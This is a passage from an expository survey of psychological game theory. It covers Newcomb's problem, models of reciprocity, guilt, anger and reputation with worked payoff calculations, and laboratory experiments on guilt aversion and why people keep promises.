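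The ordinary game may also not be about surprise. In the example, the students think an exam on the first day is 33 percent likely, whether or not they choose to anticipate it. Those who don't prepare are no more surprised than those who do. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla accept that the students know the teacher's probabilities, but define surprise by whether the students chose to anticipate the exam. That definition may suit a teacher who wants to catch lazy students, but the executioner cares about what the prisoner believes.

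### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000 and a second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being who is extremely good at predicting people has already filled the boxes. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. One-boxers say that people who take one box leave with $1 million and those who take both leave with $1,000. Two-boxers say that the million is already there or not, and that taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox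 teach us?*, recall that Newcomb himself would have taken one box, reasoning, "Why fight a God-like being?"

When Newcomb's problem is written as a psychological game, the player who chooses between the boxes is the only active player. If the predictor assigns probability q to the player taking both boxes, the second box alone is worth 1,000,000(1 − q), and both boxes together are worth 1,000 more.

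| Predictor's q | One box is worth | Both boxes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in every row, so the player takes both. The predictor's belief has to match that choice, so q is 1 and the player gets $1,000.

If someone nails the first box to the table, the player can take only the second. A correct predictor then has q = 0, and the player gets $1 million. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more at any given q, but having that option costs the player $999,000.

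Geanakoplos argues that this analysis doesn't fit the standard framework of Nash equilibrium. This is true if the predictor isn't an active player, because an extra option can never hurt the only active player in an ordinary game. But the payoffs are linear in q, so it's easy to write an ordinary game in which the predictor chooses whether to fill the box and loses something by being wrong. The player still takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the second one empty, and the player gets $1,000.

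Governments face a similar problem. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) describes the philosopher John Broome's example of a government deciding whether to expand the money supply.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Government expands** | More employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |
| **Government does not expand** | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |

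Expanding the money supply is better for the government whatever the public expects. The public knows this and expects expansion, so the result is inflation. A government that could not expand the money supply would get its second-best outcome instead of its third-best.

### May we hold the prediction fixed?

The argument for taking both boxes compares the two options at the same q. At q = 0, for instance, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. One-boxers object that this can't happen with a perfect predictor. If the prediction always matches the choice, they argue, the only possible results are $1 million for one box and $1,000 for both, and the player should compare those.

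One-boxers needn't think that their choice causes the prediction. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two symmetrical halves, in which each person has a double who does exactly what they do. By deciding to throw a stone, Leslie can make it certain that his double throws one too, although he doesn't move his double's arm. Similarly, if the predictor worked by watching an exact copy of the player, the player could make it certain that the copy took one box by deciding to take one box.

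In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul give the two-boxer's reply. They would take both boxes, so a predictor who knows them well leaves the second box empty. If they took only that box after all, the predictor would be wrong and they would get nothing. The prediction is correct in equilibrium, but someone who considers departing from the equilibrium can't assume that it will stay correct. Dekel and Gul find the same mistake in the argument that two players in identical positions should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they will presumably do the same thing. If both are going to defect, a player who cooperates instead breaks the symmetry and does worse.

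This reply shows that taking both boxes is consistent with the predictor being right. It doesn't show that the one-boxer is wrong to let the prediction vary with the choice, which is the point in dispute. A psychological game can't settle the dispute either, because psychological Nash equilibrium by definition holds beliefs fixed when a player considers a deviation. But the game does help the two-boxer answer the common taunt "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" Two-boxers can agree that they would be richer if the first box were nailed down, and still think they should take it when it isn't.

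The strength of the argument for holding the belief fixed seems to depend on where the belief comes from. In the money supply example, the public forms its expectations from what it knows about the government, and few people would advise a finance minister to hold back to ensure that the public had expected restraint. The one-boxer's case is much stronger if the predictor has run an exact copy of the player's reasoning.

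Wolpert and Benford argue that the two sides are playing different games. Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break down their joint probability:

- **The one-boxer's game:** P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y). The predictor controls how the guess depends on the choice, and the player controls P(y). With a perfect predictor, the player should take one box.
- **The two-boxer's game:** P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g). The predictor controls P(g), and the player chooses with the same probabilities whatever the guess is. The player should take both boxes.

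Nobody can play both games at once. For example, if the player takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the guess is, no predictor can always be right.

Wolpert and Benford add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to this conflict. Suppose the predictor is right 60 percent of the time, whichever choice the player makes. It then guesses "both" 60 percent of the time when the player takes both boxes, but only 40 percent when the player takes one. If the guess were independent of the choice, these figures would be equal. So any accuracy above 50 percent rules out independence, unless the player is certain to make one particular choice. The argument for taking one box also needs only slight accuracy. If the player weighs the possible guesses by how likely they are given each choice, one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of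 the time.

Wolpert and Benford regard the paradox as resolved, but a person facing the boxes still has to decide which game it is. They note that in conventional game theory, the player would have to move first in the one-boxer's game, which contradicts the story. This supports two-boxers only if conventional game theory is the right way to think about the problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks that it needs changing. His paper *Dependency Equilibria* proposes an equilibrium concept for ordinary games in which each player may take the other players' actions to depend on his or her own. A player then evaluates an action by what the others would probably do given that action, instead of holding their behaviour fixed. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Spohn had long thought otherwise. His concept allows the kind of reasoning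 that Dekel and Gul reject, so choosing between it and Nash equilibrium means taking a side in the same dispute.

### A one-in-a-thousand doubt

Weber keeps the usual rules of game theory but allows the player some doubt about the story. Suppose the player thinks there is a probability p that the predictor can still change the contents of the second box after seeing the choice. If it can, taking one box brings $1 million and taking both brings $1,000. If it can't, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one. Let x be the amount that is already in the second box. The two options are then worth

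One box: p · 1,000,000 + (1 − p) · x

Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) · x

Even a convinced two-boxer does at least as well by taking one box if the probability p that the predictor can cheat is 0.001 or more.

In Weber's model, the predictor knows p and works out what the player will do, so it is always right in equilibrium. It leaves the box empty for players whose p is below 0.001 and fills it for everyone else. The player therefore can't learn from a long record of correct predictions whether the predictor can still change the box.

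In the original story, the predictor has already acted and can't change anything, so p is zero and Weber answers a slightly different question. But people may not fully believe this part of the story, and their doubts might explain why some take one box. Changing the sums of money would help to distinguish this explanation from the one-boxer's own. If the first box held $900,000 instead of $1,000, Weber's player would take one box only if p was at least 0.9. A one-boxer who thought the predictor was 99 percent accurate would still take one box, because one box would be worth $990,000 on average and both boxes $910,000.

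## Which motives need belief-dependent utility?

A motive needs belief-dependent utility if a player with that motive ranks outcomes based on what the players believe as well as what they do. Otherwise, an ordinary utility function can represent it.

Altruism and a dislike of inequality can both be modeled with utility that depends only on material payoffs, so we don't need to know what the other person expected. Suppose a player must split 10 with someone else, keeping either 9 or 1. If she values each unit the other person gets at a, keeping 9 is worth 9 + a and keeping 1 is worth 1 + 9a, so she keeps 9 whenever a is below 1. If she instead dislikes unequal payoffs, the gap is 8 either way, so she keeps 9 unless she minds being ahead much more than being behind.

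Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, point out that people who care only about the final distribution cannot care how it came about. But an ordinary utility function can depend on every move in the game. It can therefore represent a worker who likes to answer a high wage with hard work, whatever the employer was thinking. Belief-dependent utility is needed when the worker would find the same wage generous or not depending on what the employer expected in return.

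### Repaying kindness

People will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, and they do both more readily when it costs less. Rabin built his 1993 model around these three observations. To illustrate the third, he imagines that one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. He suggests that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million.

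Rabin's model added a hostile equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, but it can also remove equilibria, as it does in the game of chicken. Two countries each choose whether to dare or back down. If only one dares, it gets 2X and the other gets 0. If both back down, each gets X, and if both dare, each loses 2X. In the ordinary equilibria, one country dares and the other backs down. But in Rabin's model, the country that backs down knows that the other is hurting it for gain. When X is below 1/4, his formulas imply that this country would rather dare too and lose 2X.

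Kindness in this model has to be voluntary. If the rules force player 2 to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, her cooperation isn't kind, so player 1 defects. Rabin also proved that no equilibrium has one player being kind and the other unkind, and that every game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody is kind. Baumann and Baumann (2025) studied the mathematics of these equilibria and how to calculate them in Python.

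In Rabin's model, players choose whole strategies at the start, which causes problems when they actually move in turn. Suppose a firm pays a low or high wage, and the worker then chooses low or high effort. The first number in each cell is the firm's profit and the second is the worker's material payoff.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Low wage** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **High wage** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

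In a game of this kind, Rabin's model has an equilibrium in which the firm pays a high wage and the worker would work hard even for a low one. She never receives a low wage in this equilibrium, so the equilibrium does not depend on whether she would want to work hard for one. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, players reassess each other's kindness after every move. A worker who gets a low wage concludes that the firm chose it on purpose, so she has no reason to be kind.

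They measure player i's kindness to player j as

κᵢⱼ = (what i expects j to get) − ½ · (the most i could give j + the least i could give j)

where all three amounts depend on what i believes the others will do. Player i's utility in a two-player game is then

uᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ · κᵢⱼ · κⱼᵢ

where πᵢ is i's material payoff and θᵢ is i's sensitivity to reciprocity. The last term is positive when both players are kind or both are unkind. Player i has to act on an estimate of κⱼᵢ. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger admit that they have no deep reason for using the average of the highest and lowest payoffs as the dividing line.

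To judge a high wage, the worker has to consider what the firm expected her to do after a low one, so backward induction can fail here, as it can in the trust game. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger considered all the decision points together and proved that an equilibrium always exists in these games, which the 1989 existence theorem did not cover.

### The take-or-give game

Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a turn-taking game that depends on this kind of reciprocity and has no pure equilibrium. Player 1 can stay, which gives player 2 a payoff of 5, or reach out. If player 1 reaches out, player 2 can take, which leaves 1 for player 1 and 9 for herself, or give, which reverses those payoffs.

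Let p be the probability that player 1 gives to player 2 taking. By reaching out, player 1 expects to give her 9p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 8p. Player 1's kindness is therefore

(1 + 8p) − ½ · (5 + 1 + 8p) = 4p − 2

Reaching out was kind if player 1 expected her to take, because it offered her 9 instead of 5, but unkind if player 1 expected her to give, because it would have left her with 1.

Player 2's own kindness is 1 − 5 = −4 if she takes and 9 − 5 = 4 if she gives. Taking is therefore worth 9 − 4θ(4p − 2) to her and giving is worth 1 + 4θ(4p − 2). For θ = 1, the values are:

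| p | Player 1's kindness | Taking is worth | Giving is worth | Player 2's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 17 | −7 | Take |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Take |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Give |

If player 1 is certain that she will take, she wants to give, and if player 1 is certain that she will give, she wants to take. This happens for every θ above 1/2. In equilibrium she must be indifferent, so θ(4p − 2) = 1, and therefore

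p = 1/2 + 1/(4θ)

As θ rises, p falls from 1 towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so player 2 gives less than half the time however much she cares about reciprocity.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to interpret such probabilities as shares of a population. With θ = 1, three quarters of the people in player 2's position take. If more of them gave, people who reached out would be hoping for the payoff of 9, so fewer recipients would feel they owed anything in return.

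The model handles large stakes less convincingly. Rabin divides kindness by the range of possible payoffs, so it stays between −1 and 1/2 however much money is involved. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger skip this step and multiply one sum of money by another, so the reciprocity term grows faster than the payoffs. In the game above, a player 2 with θ = 0.4 always takes, but if we multiply all the payoffs by ten, p falls to 0.5625 and she gives about 44 percent of the time. This contradicts Rabin's third observation unless we choose a smaller θ for larger stakes.

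### Which bad options should count?

An option that nobody would choose can distort this measure of kindness. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, a proposer can split 10 evenly or make a greedy offer of 9 for himself and 1 for the responder. The responder can reject the greedy offer, which leaves both with nothing. If the proposer expects her to accept, the greedy offer has a kindness of 1 − 3 = −2. Suppose the proposer could also set off a bomb that costs each of them 100. The average of the responder's highest and lowest payoffs then drops from 3 to −47.5, so the greedy offer counts as very kind.

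Merely refraining from seriously harming someone is hardly a favour, so both versions of the theory exclude some options from the calculation of the lowest payoff a player could give another. Rabin excludes an option if, given what the player believes the other will do, a different option would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 rule excludes an option only if a different one would never be worse for anyone, whatever the others did, and would sometimes be better for someone.

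Both rules exclude the bomb, but they give different results in the wage game. Suppose the firm is sure that the worker will match effort to the wage. Each of them then gets 1 from a high wage and 0 from a low wage. Rabin's rule excludes the low wage, so the high wage is the only option left and has a kindness of zero. The worker has no kindness to return and chooses low effort. High wages therefore can't lead to high effort in equilibrium. Isoni and Sugden (2018) describe the same problem in a trust game in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*.

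Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's rule keeps the low wage in the comparison used to measure kindness, because the firm would earn more from the low wage than from the high wage if the worker chose low effort. The high wage then has a kindness of 1/2, and a worker whose θ is at least 1 reciprocates with high effort.

Isoni and Sugden argue that this rule gives strange answers elsewhere. In their example, player 1 can hold, which gives both players 0, or send. If player 1 sends, player 2 can return, which gives both 1, or keep. Consider two versions:

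- Keeping gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5 and player 2 a payoff of −0.5.
- Keeping gives both players 0.5.

Player 2 gains nothing materially by keeping in either version. But under the 2004 rule, if player 1 is sure that player 2 will return, sending is kind in the first version and neutral in the second.

In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) accepted this criticism and revised the rule. The new rule leaves out an option if another never pays the chooser less and sometimes pays more. Sending is then neutral in both versions, and a high wage is still kind in the wage game. They say they have never come across another game in which the change matters.

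They still reject Rabin's rule, partly because it makes kindness change abruptly. The kindness of a high wage drops from 0.75 to 0 as the firm's confidence in high effort rises past 50 percent. They also point out that we still think friends who treat us well are kind, even if they expect to benefit from the friendship.

Isoni and Sugden have a wider objection. They imagine a worker who reasons that the firm raised her wage only to make her work harder, so she may pursue her own interest too. They see trust as the start of a joint activity rather than a gift, and think people who return it are doing their part, a motive they call reciprocal cooperation. The revised rule does not answer this objection. Under that rule, a high wage still counts as kind only because the worker could have chosen low effort, even though the firm was certain she would not.

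A worker who wants to do her part once the firm has done its part can rank the four outcomes of the wage game without knowing what the firm believed. If Isoni and Sugden are right about trust, an ordinary game without belief-dependent utility may be enough to represent at least this simple form of it.

### Guilt and reciprocity pull in opposite directions

Guilt and reciprocity can both lead a worker to answer a high wage with high effort, but the firm's expectations affect the two motives differently. Let q be the probability the firm assigns to high effort after a high wage, and suppose the firm expects low effort after a low wage.

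For a worker who cares about reciprocity, a high wage has a kindness of 1 − q/2, which falls as q rises because the firm expects her to gain less from the wage if she works hard. High effort lowers her material payoff by 1 under either motive. Under reciprocity, it raises her reciprocity term by θ(2 − q). Under simple guilt, it avoids guilt of 2θq, because the firm expects 2q − 1 and gets −1 if she chooses low effort. The table shows how much better high effort is than low effort under each motive when θ is 0.75.

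| q | Under reciprocity | Under guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

A firm that convinces its workers that it is counting on them therefore encourages those who feel guilt and discourages those who care about reciprocity. Both groups change their minds at 2/3 only because of the chosen values of θ, but the opposite directions of their responses do not depend on those values. Battigalli and Dufwenberg make the same comparison for a trust game.

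Guilt and reciprocity also require different information to define. Battigalli and colleagues note in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* that we can define guilt, disappointment and anxiety from material results and beliefs about them, without knowing the rules of the game. Reciprocity also depends on what else a player could have done. If the firm had no choice but to pay a high wage, the worker would have no kindness to reciprocate, but she could still feel guilty about disappointing the firm.

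People may also have several motives at once. Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay It Forward*, combine altruism, dislike of inequality and indirect reciprocity to explain why someone who has received a gift might give to a stranger. In their experiment, altruism and indirect reciprocity encouraged people to pass kindness on, while dislike of inequality discouraged it.

### Frustration and anger

People often become angry when they unexpectedly fail to get something they want. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, define a player's frustration at a point h in the game as

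Fᵢ(h) = max(E[πᵢ] − maxₐ E[πᵢ | h, a], 0)

E[πᵢ] is the material payoff the player expected at the start. The second term is the highest payoff the player can now expect from any available action a. Frustration is how far this payoff falls short of the original expectation.

If disappointment replaced frustration, a plan for revenge could create the motive for carrying it out. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to end a game at once, which would give her 1. If player 1 continues, she can choose 2 for each of them or a destructive act that leaves her with 0. If she had planned the destructive act, she would now expect less than she did at first, and her disappointment could give her a reason to go through with it. But her frustration is zero, because she can still get 2, more than the 1 she first expected.

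Frustration is also zero at the start of a game. The payoff a player initially expects is an average over the first moves the player might make, so it can't exceed the expected payoff of the best move.

Frustration makes a player want to reduce other people's payoffs. In the simplest version, with two players, a frustrated player i chooses the action with the highest expected value of

πᵢ − θᵢ · Fᵢ · πⱼ

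Take the responder who receives the greedy offer, and suppose she had planned to accept it if it came. Rejecting is worth 0 to her. For θ = 0.05, accepting is worth the following:

| Probability she gave to an even split | Her frustration | Accepting is worth | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | Accept |
| 1 | 4 | −0.8 | Reject |

There are two pure equilibria. In one, the responder expects the greedy offer and accepts it. In the other, she expects an even split and would angrily reject anything less, so the proposer splits the money evenly. She never becomes angry in either equilibrium, but her readiness to do so raises her payoff from 1 to 5 in the second. Battigalli and colleagues show that in two-player games where one player moves and the other responds, a responder who is prone to anger never gets less money than one who is not.

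Her own plan can matter too. Suppose she thinks the two offers equally likely and θ is 1/15. If she plans to accept a greedy offer, she expects 3, so her frustration when she gets one is 2. Accepting is then worth −0.2, so she would rather reject. If she plans to reject it, she expects 2.5, and her frustration is 1.5. Accepting is then worth 0.1, so she would rather accept. The only plan she can carry out without wanting to change it is to accept with probability 1/3.

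Battigalli and colleagues consider three views about who becomes the target of this anger. In one of their examples, Penny is frustrated and can punish Abe, Ben or Don. She can punish Don most efficiently, then Ben, then Abe. Don had no choice to make. Ben could have prevented her loss, but only by correctly guessing the result of a chance event, and only Abe could have meant to cause it.

| Version of anger | Whom Penny blames | Whom she punishes if angry enough |
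|---|---|---|
| Simple anger | Everyone | Don |
| Anger from blaming behaviour | Those who could have prevented her loss | Ben |
| Anger from blaming intentions | Those she thinks meant to cause it | Abe |

Simple anger can explain why someone who hits his thumb with a hammer might shout at a bystander. Battigalli and colleagues connect it with evidence that police get more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when a local football team loses a game it was favoured to win. The other two versions of anger rule out anger at blameless people. In all three, frustration depends on the angry person's own expectations, but blaming intentions also requires him to have beliefs about what other people believed.

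Anger and reciprocity can both explain why people reject greedy offers, but they make different predictions about offers that the responder expects. Under the anger theory, a responder who fully expected a greedy offer feels no frustration and accepts it. Under reciprocity, she may still reject it, because expecting the offer doesn't make it less unkind. The predictions also differ for the proposer. Under reciprocity, he may make a greedy offer even when he is sure she will reject it, to punish her for her hostile plan. Under the anger theory, he can't be frustrated before the game begins, so he makes the offer he expects to pay him most.

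### What will people think?

Disliking dishonesty and disliking a reputation for dishonesty are different motives, and only the second needs belief-dependent utility. Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate the second with a model that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg published in 2018. Someone rolls a die in private, reports the result, and receives the reported number in money, with a six counting as 0. An audience sees the report but not the roll.

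Let x be the roll and y the report. If the person simply dislikes cheating, utility is

y − θ · max(y − x, 0)

This depends only on the roll and the report, so it fits an ordinary game. The person reports honestly if θ is above 1 and always reports 5 if θ is below 1. If the person cares instead about seeming to cheat, utility is

y − θ · (the average amount of cheating the audience suspects after hearing y)

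The actual roll no longer appears in the formula, and the audience's suspicion depends on how it thinks people behave.

Everyone being honest is never an equilibrium, because the audience would believe every report and anyone could report 5 without arousing suspicion. If everyone reported 5, the audience would suspect average cheating of (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/6 = 2.5. A report of 5 would then be worth 5 − 2.5θ, while a report of 0 is always worth 0, because nobody can cheat by claiming the lowest amount. So if θ is above 2, everyone reporting 5 isn't an equilibrium either. In equilibrium, some people must lie while others are honest or lie by less than they could.

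In a simple equilibrium for θ = 6, everyone who rolls 1 to 5 tells the truth, and those who roll a 0 are equally likely to report each number from 1 to 5. One sixth of the people who report any given y are lying, each by the full amount y, so the audience suspects average cheating of y/6. Every report is worth y − 6 · y/6 = 0, so nobody can do better by changing theirs. An honest person who rolls a 5 is no happier than someone who rolls a 0 and reports a 5, because the audience can't tell them apart.

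If the audience could see the roll afterwards, suspected cheating would equal actual cheating, and the two utility functions would be the same. As with Bernheim's conformists, what others learn after the last move would affect how a player behaves.

People may also care what others think of their character. In the models that Battigalli and Dufwenberg survey, a person with little desire to do good may still give to charity to seem generous. This could explain why people seldom give anonymously. People can also care about their own later opinion of themselves. In work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people who will forget their reasons for acting do good deeds partly so that they can think well of themselves when they look back.

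## Do people's choices depend on beliefs in the way these models say?

For more than two decades, economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether motives such as guilt and anger affect people's choices in the way these models predict. They have studied guilt far more than any other motive, and several of the main experiments were attempts to fix a weakness in an earlier one.

### Guesses about guesses

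In 2000, the economists Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published the first experiment designed to test a psychological game. One person decided how much money to give another, much as Tipper did. In some versions, the recipient could first choose to take a fixed sum instead of the gift. Dufwenberg and Gneezy asked recipients to guess the gift, asked givers to guess the recipients' guess, and paid both for accuracy. If givers dislike disappointing people, those who think the recipient expects more should give more. They generally did, according to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey.

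Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) used the same method to study promises. The game was the earlier trust game with a die added. The first mover can stay out, which gives each player $5, or trust the second mover. A second mover who chooses Don't Roll gets $14 and leaves the first mover with nothing. A second mover who chooses Roll gets $10, and the first mover gets $12, or nothing if the die shows a one. A first mover who ends up with nothing therefore cannot tell whether the second mover chose Don't Roll or the die showed a one.

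After everyone had chosen, first movers guessed what percentage of second movers had chosen Roll. Second movers guessed the average guess of the first movers who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. The game had five versions, each played by between 42 and 49 pairs of students.

| Version | Second movers who chose Roll | Average guess of those who chose Roll | Average guess of those who did not |
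|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 44% | 54 | 40 |
| Second mover can write first | 67% | 73 | 45 |
| First mover can write first | 39% | 70 | 50 |
| No messages, staying out pays $7 | 25% | 69 | 42 |
| Second mover can write first, staying out pays $7 | 49% | 67 | 37 |

In every version, second movers who chose Roll thought that first movers had expected it more. A message from the second mover made trust and Roll more common, while a message from the first mover had little effect.

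Many second movers promised in their message to choose Roll. Of those who promised, 79 percent chose Roll, compared with 33 percent of the others. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that a promise raises the first mover's expectations, which makes disappointing the first mover more unpleasant.

The guesses give this explanation only partial support. Second movers who had promised guessed 63 percent on average, compared with 55 percent for the others. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression, each extra point in the guess is associated with an increase of at most about 1.1 percentage points in the probability of choosing Roll. The 8-point difference in guesses could therefore account for only about 9 points of the 46-point gap in how often the two groups chose Roll. People who already meant to choose Roll may have been more willing to promise it, or people may dislike breaking their word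 regardless of what anyone expects.

### Does the belief cause the choice?

A link between guesses and choices doesn't show that the guesses influenced the choices. People tend to think that others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A second mover who chooses Roll out of simple generosity may think that most people would do the same, and that first movers expect it.

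This reasoning needn't be a mistake. Suppose nobody knows what share of people would choose Roll, and every share from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. Someone who would choose Roll can treat that choice as one piece of evidence about people in general and use Bayes' rule to raise their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who would not choose Roll lowers it to 1/3. First movers can make the same inference from what they would do as second movers. So a second mover who chooses Roll thinks a first mover's estimate is 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, which averages 5/9, or 56 percent. By the same calculation, a second mover who doesn't choose Roll guesses 4/9, or 44 percent. Even without any guilt, then, the two guesses differ by 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. The actual gap was about 15 points in the version without messages and with $5 for staying out, and between 20 and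 30 points in the other versions.

Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that they could not rule out such an effect. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) tried to remove it by asking each partner to guess how people would behave and showing that guess to the person who had to decide. That person's own inclinations could not have influenced the partner's guess.

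The three experiments involved 455 students in Sweden and Norway. The first was a dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the recipient has no choice. The second was a trust game in which money sent by the first mover grew fivefold. The third was Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages. The last column of the table gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each correlation.

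| Experiment | Pairs analysed | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.08 | −0.29 to 0.14 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.09 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Trust game with a die | 44 | −0.07 | −0.36 to 0.23 |

In the third experiment, the guesses shown to people who chose Roll averaged 42 percent, compared with 46 percent for people who did not. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that false consensus may have produced the earlier findings. Their results make a strong effect of expectations unlikely in these games, though the ranges are consistent with a modest one.

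The researchers did not tell the guessers that their partners would see their guesses, because a recipient who knew this and hoped for a large gift could have exaggerated. But the people who had to decide knew about this omission. Battigalli and Dufwenberg object that they may have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding, in which case the experimenters no longer controlled what participants believed about the game. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to see why such suspicions would make people ignore their partner's expectations in three different games. Many later experimenters have used the same technique.

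### People who like to exceed expectations

Expectations could also matter to many people without visibly affecting their average choice. In 2015 Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner proposed that people may dislike falling short of expectations and also enjoy exceeding them.

A simple model shows how these motives can cancel out. Suppose a dictator is considering adding a dollar to a gift, and the recipient thinks there is a probability P that the gift will be larger than the one planned. The extra dollar reduces the dictator's guilt about the larger gifts the recipient had hoped for, and increases the pleasure of beating the smaller ones. If guilt has weight θ and surprise has weight s, the dollar is worth

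θP + s(1 − P)

to the dictator and costs 1.

| Dictator | Value of the extra dollar if P = 0.2 | Value if P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly guilt (θ = 1.5, s = 0.5) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Mostly surprise (θ = 0.5, s = 1.5) | 1.3 | 0.7 |

If half of dictators give an extra dollar only when the recipient expects a lot, and the other half only when the recipient expects little, the average gift will not depend on expectations. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner found both kinds of response in dictator games. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) mentions their work as a possible way to reconcile Ellingsen and colleagues' results with studies that support guilt aversion.

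Reciprocity could hide the effect of guilt in a similar way, because it makes people less generous towards someone who expects a lot from them. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016, *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal*) looked for this in a trust game and found little evidence that the choices of guilt-prone and reciprocal people were cancelling each other out.

### Why do people keep promises?

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena, Germany, first exchanged short messages in pairs, and most promised to choose Roll if they got the chance. The computer then made one member of each pair the dictator, who faced the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's second movers, with euros instead of dollars.

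Half the dictators then got a new recipient, who had exchanged messages with somebody else. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation. Recipients knew that a switch was possible but not whether one had happened, so their expectations could not depend on it. If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, a dictator should treat a recipient who was promised something by somebody else the same as one the dictator made that promise to.

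The table covers the dictators who had promised to choose Roll. The middle column shows their second-order belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanberg measured this belief by asking them to guess the recipient's guess.

| Recipient | Dictator's second-order belief | Chose Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Had the dictator's own promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| Had a promise from somebody else | 0.76 | 54% |
| Had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

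Dictators thought the first two groups of recipients expected almost the same thing, but chose Roll much more often for the first. This difference appeared in all six sessions. They thought the second and third groups expected different things, but chose Roll about as often for both.

These results suggest that people want to keep their own word. Vanberg points out that they may still do so to avoid guilt, in which case the disagreement is about whether guilt comes from leaving the other person with a worse outcome than they expected or from breaking the promise itself. Only the first explanation needs belief-dependent utility. Making a promise is a move in the game, so an ordinary utility function can capture the second by subtracting something when a player breaks a promise.

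The design has two limits. Both partners wrote messages before they knew who would be the dictator, so some dictators may have felt bound by a mutual agreement rather than by the promise itself. Vanberg also varied expectations only by pairing dictators with recipients they had promised nothing, so dictators might still care about expectations they created themselves.

Some evidence also goes against the idea that people simply dislike breaking their word. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let people send either a bare promise or nothing. People behaved much as they did when they could send no messages, whereas messages in their own words had worked far better. Charness and Dufwenberg took this as support mainly for guilt about disappointing others' expectations. But a ready-made sentence may also feel less like giving one's word.

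### Changing the expectation and keeping the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied recipients' expectations without changing partners. The dictator first sends a message, often a promise, and the recipient decides whether to stay in the game. Both then learn whether a chance device is reliable or unreliable. The dictator has a 5/6 chance of being able to keep the promise with the reliable device and a 1/6 chance with the unreliable one. Only the dictator then learns whether the promise can be kept.

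Dictators who can keep their promise choose between five levels of performance. At one extreme they keep $14 and the recipient gets nothing, and at the other they keep $10 and the recipient gets $12. Suppose the recipient expects full performance whenever it is possible. That is an average of $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Under simple guilt with θ = 1.5, the dictator's utility is then as follows:

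| Recipient gets | Dictator keeps | Utility, reliable device | Utility, unreliable device |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $14 | −1 | 11 |
| $3 | $13 | 2.5 | **13** |
| $6 | $12 | 6 | 12 |
| $9 | $11 | 9.5 | 11 |
| $12 | $10 | **10** | 10 |

This dictator keeps the promise in full with the reliable device but gives only $3 with the unreliable one. A dictator who cared only about keeping promises would do the same in both cases. Recipients found out at the end whether the dictator had been able to keep the promise, so dictators could not use the device as an excuse.

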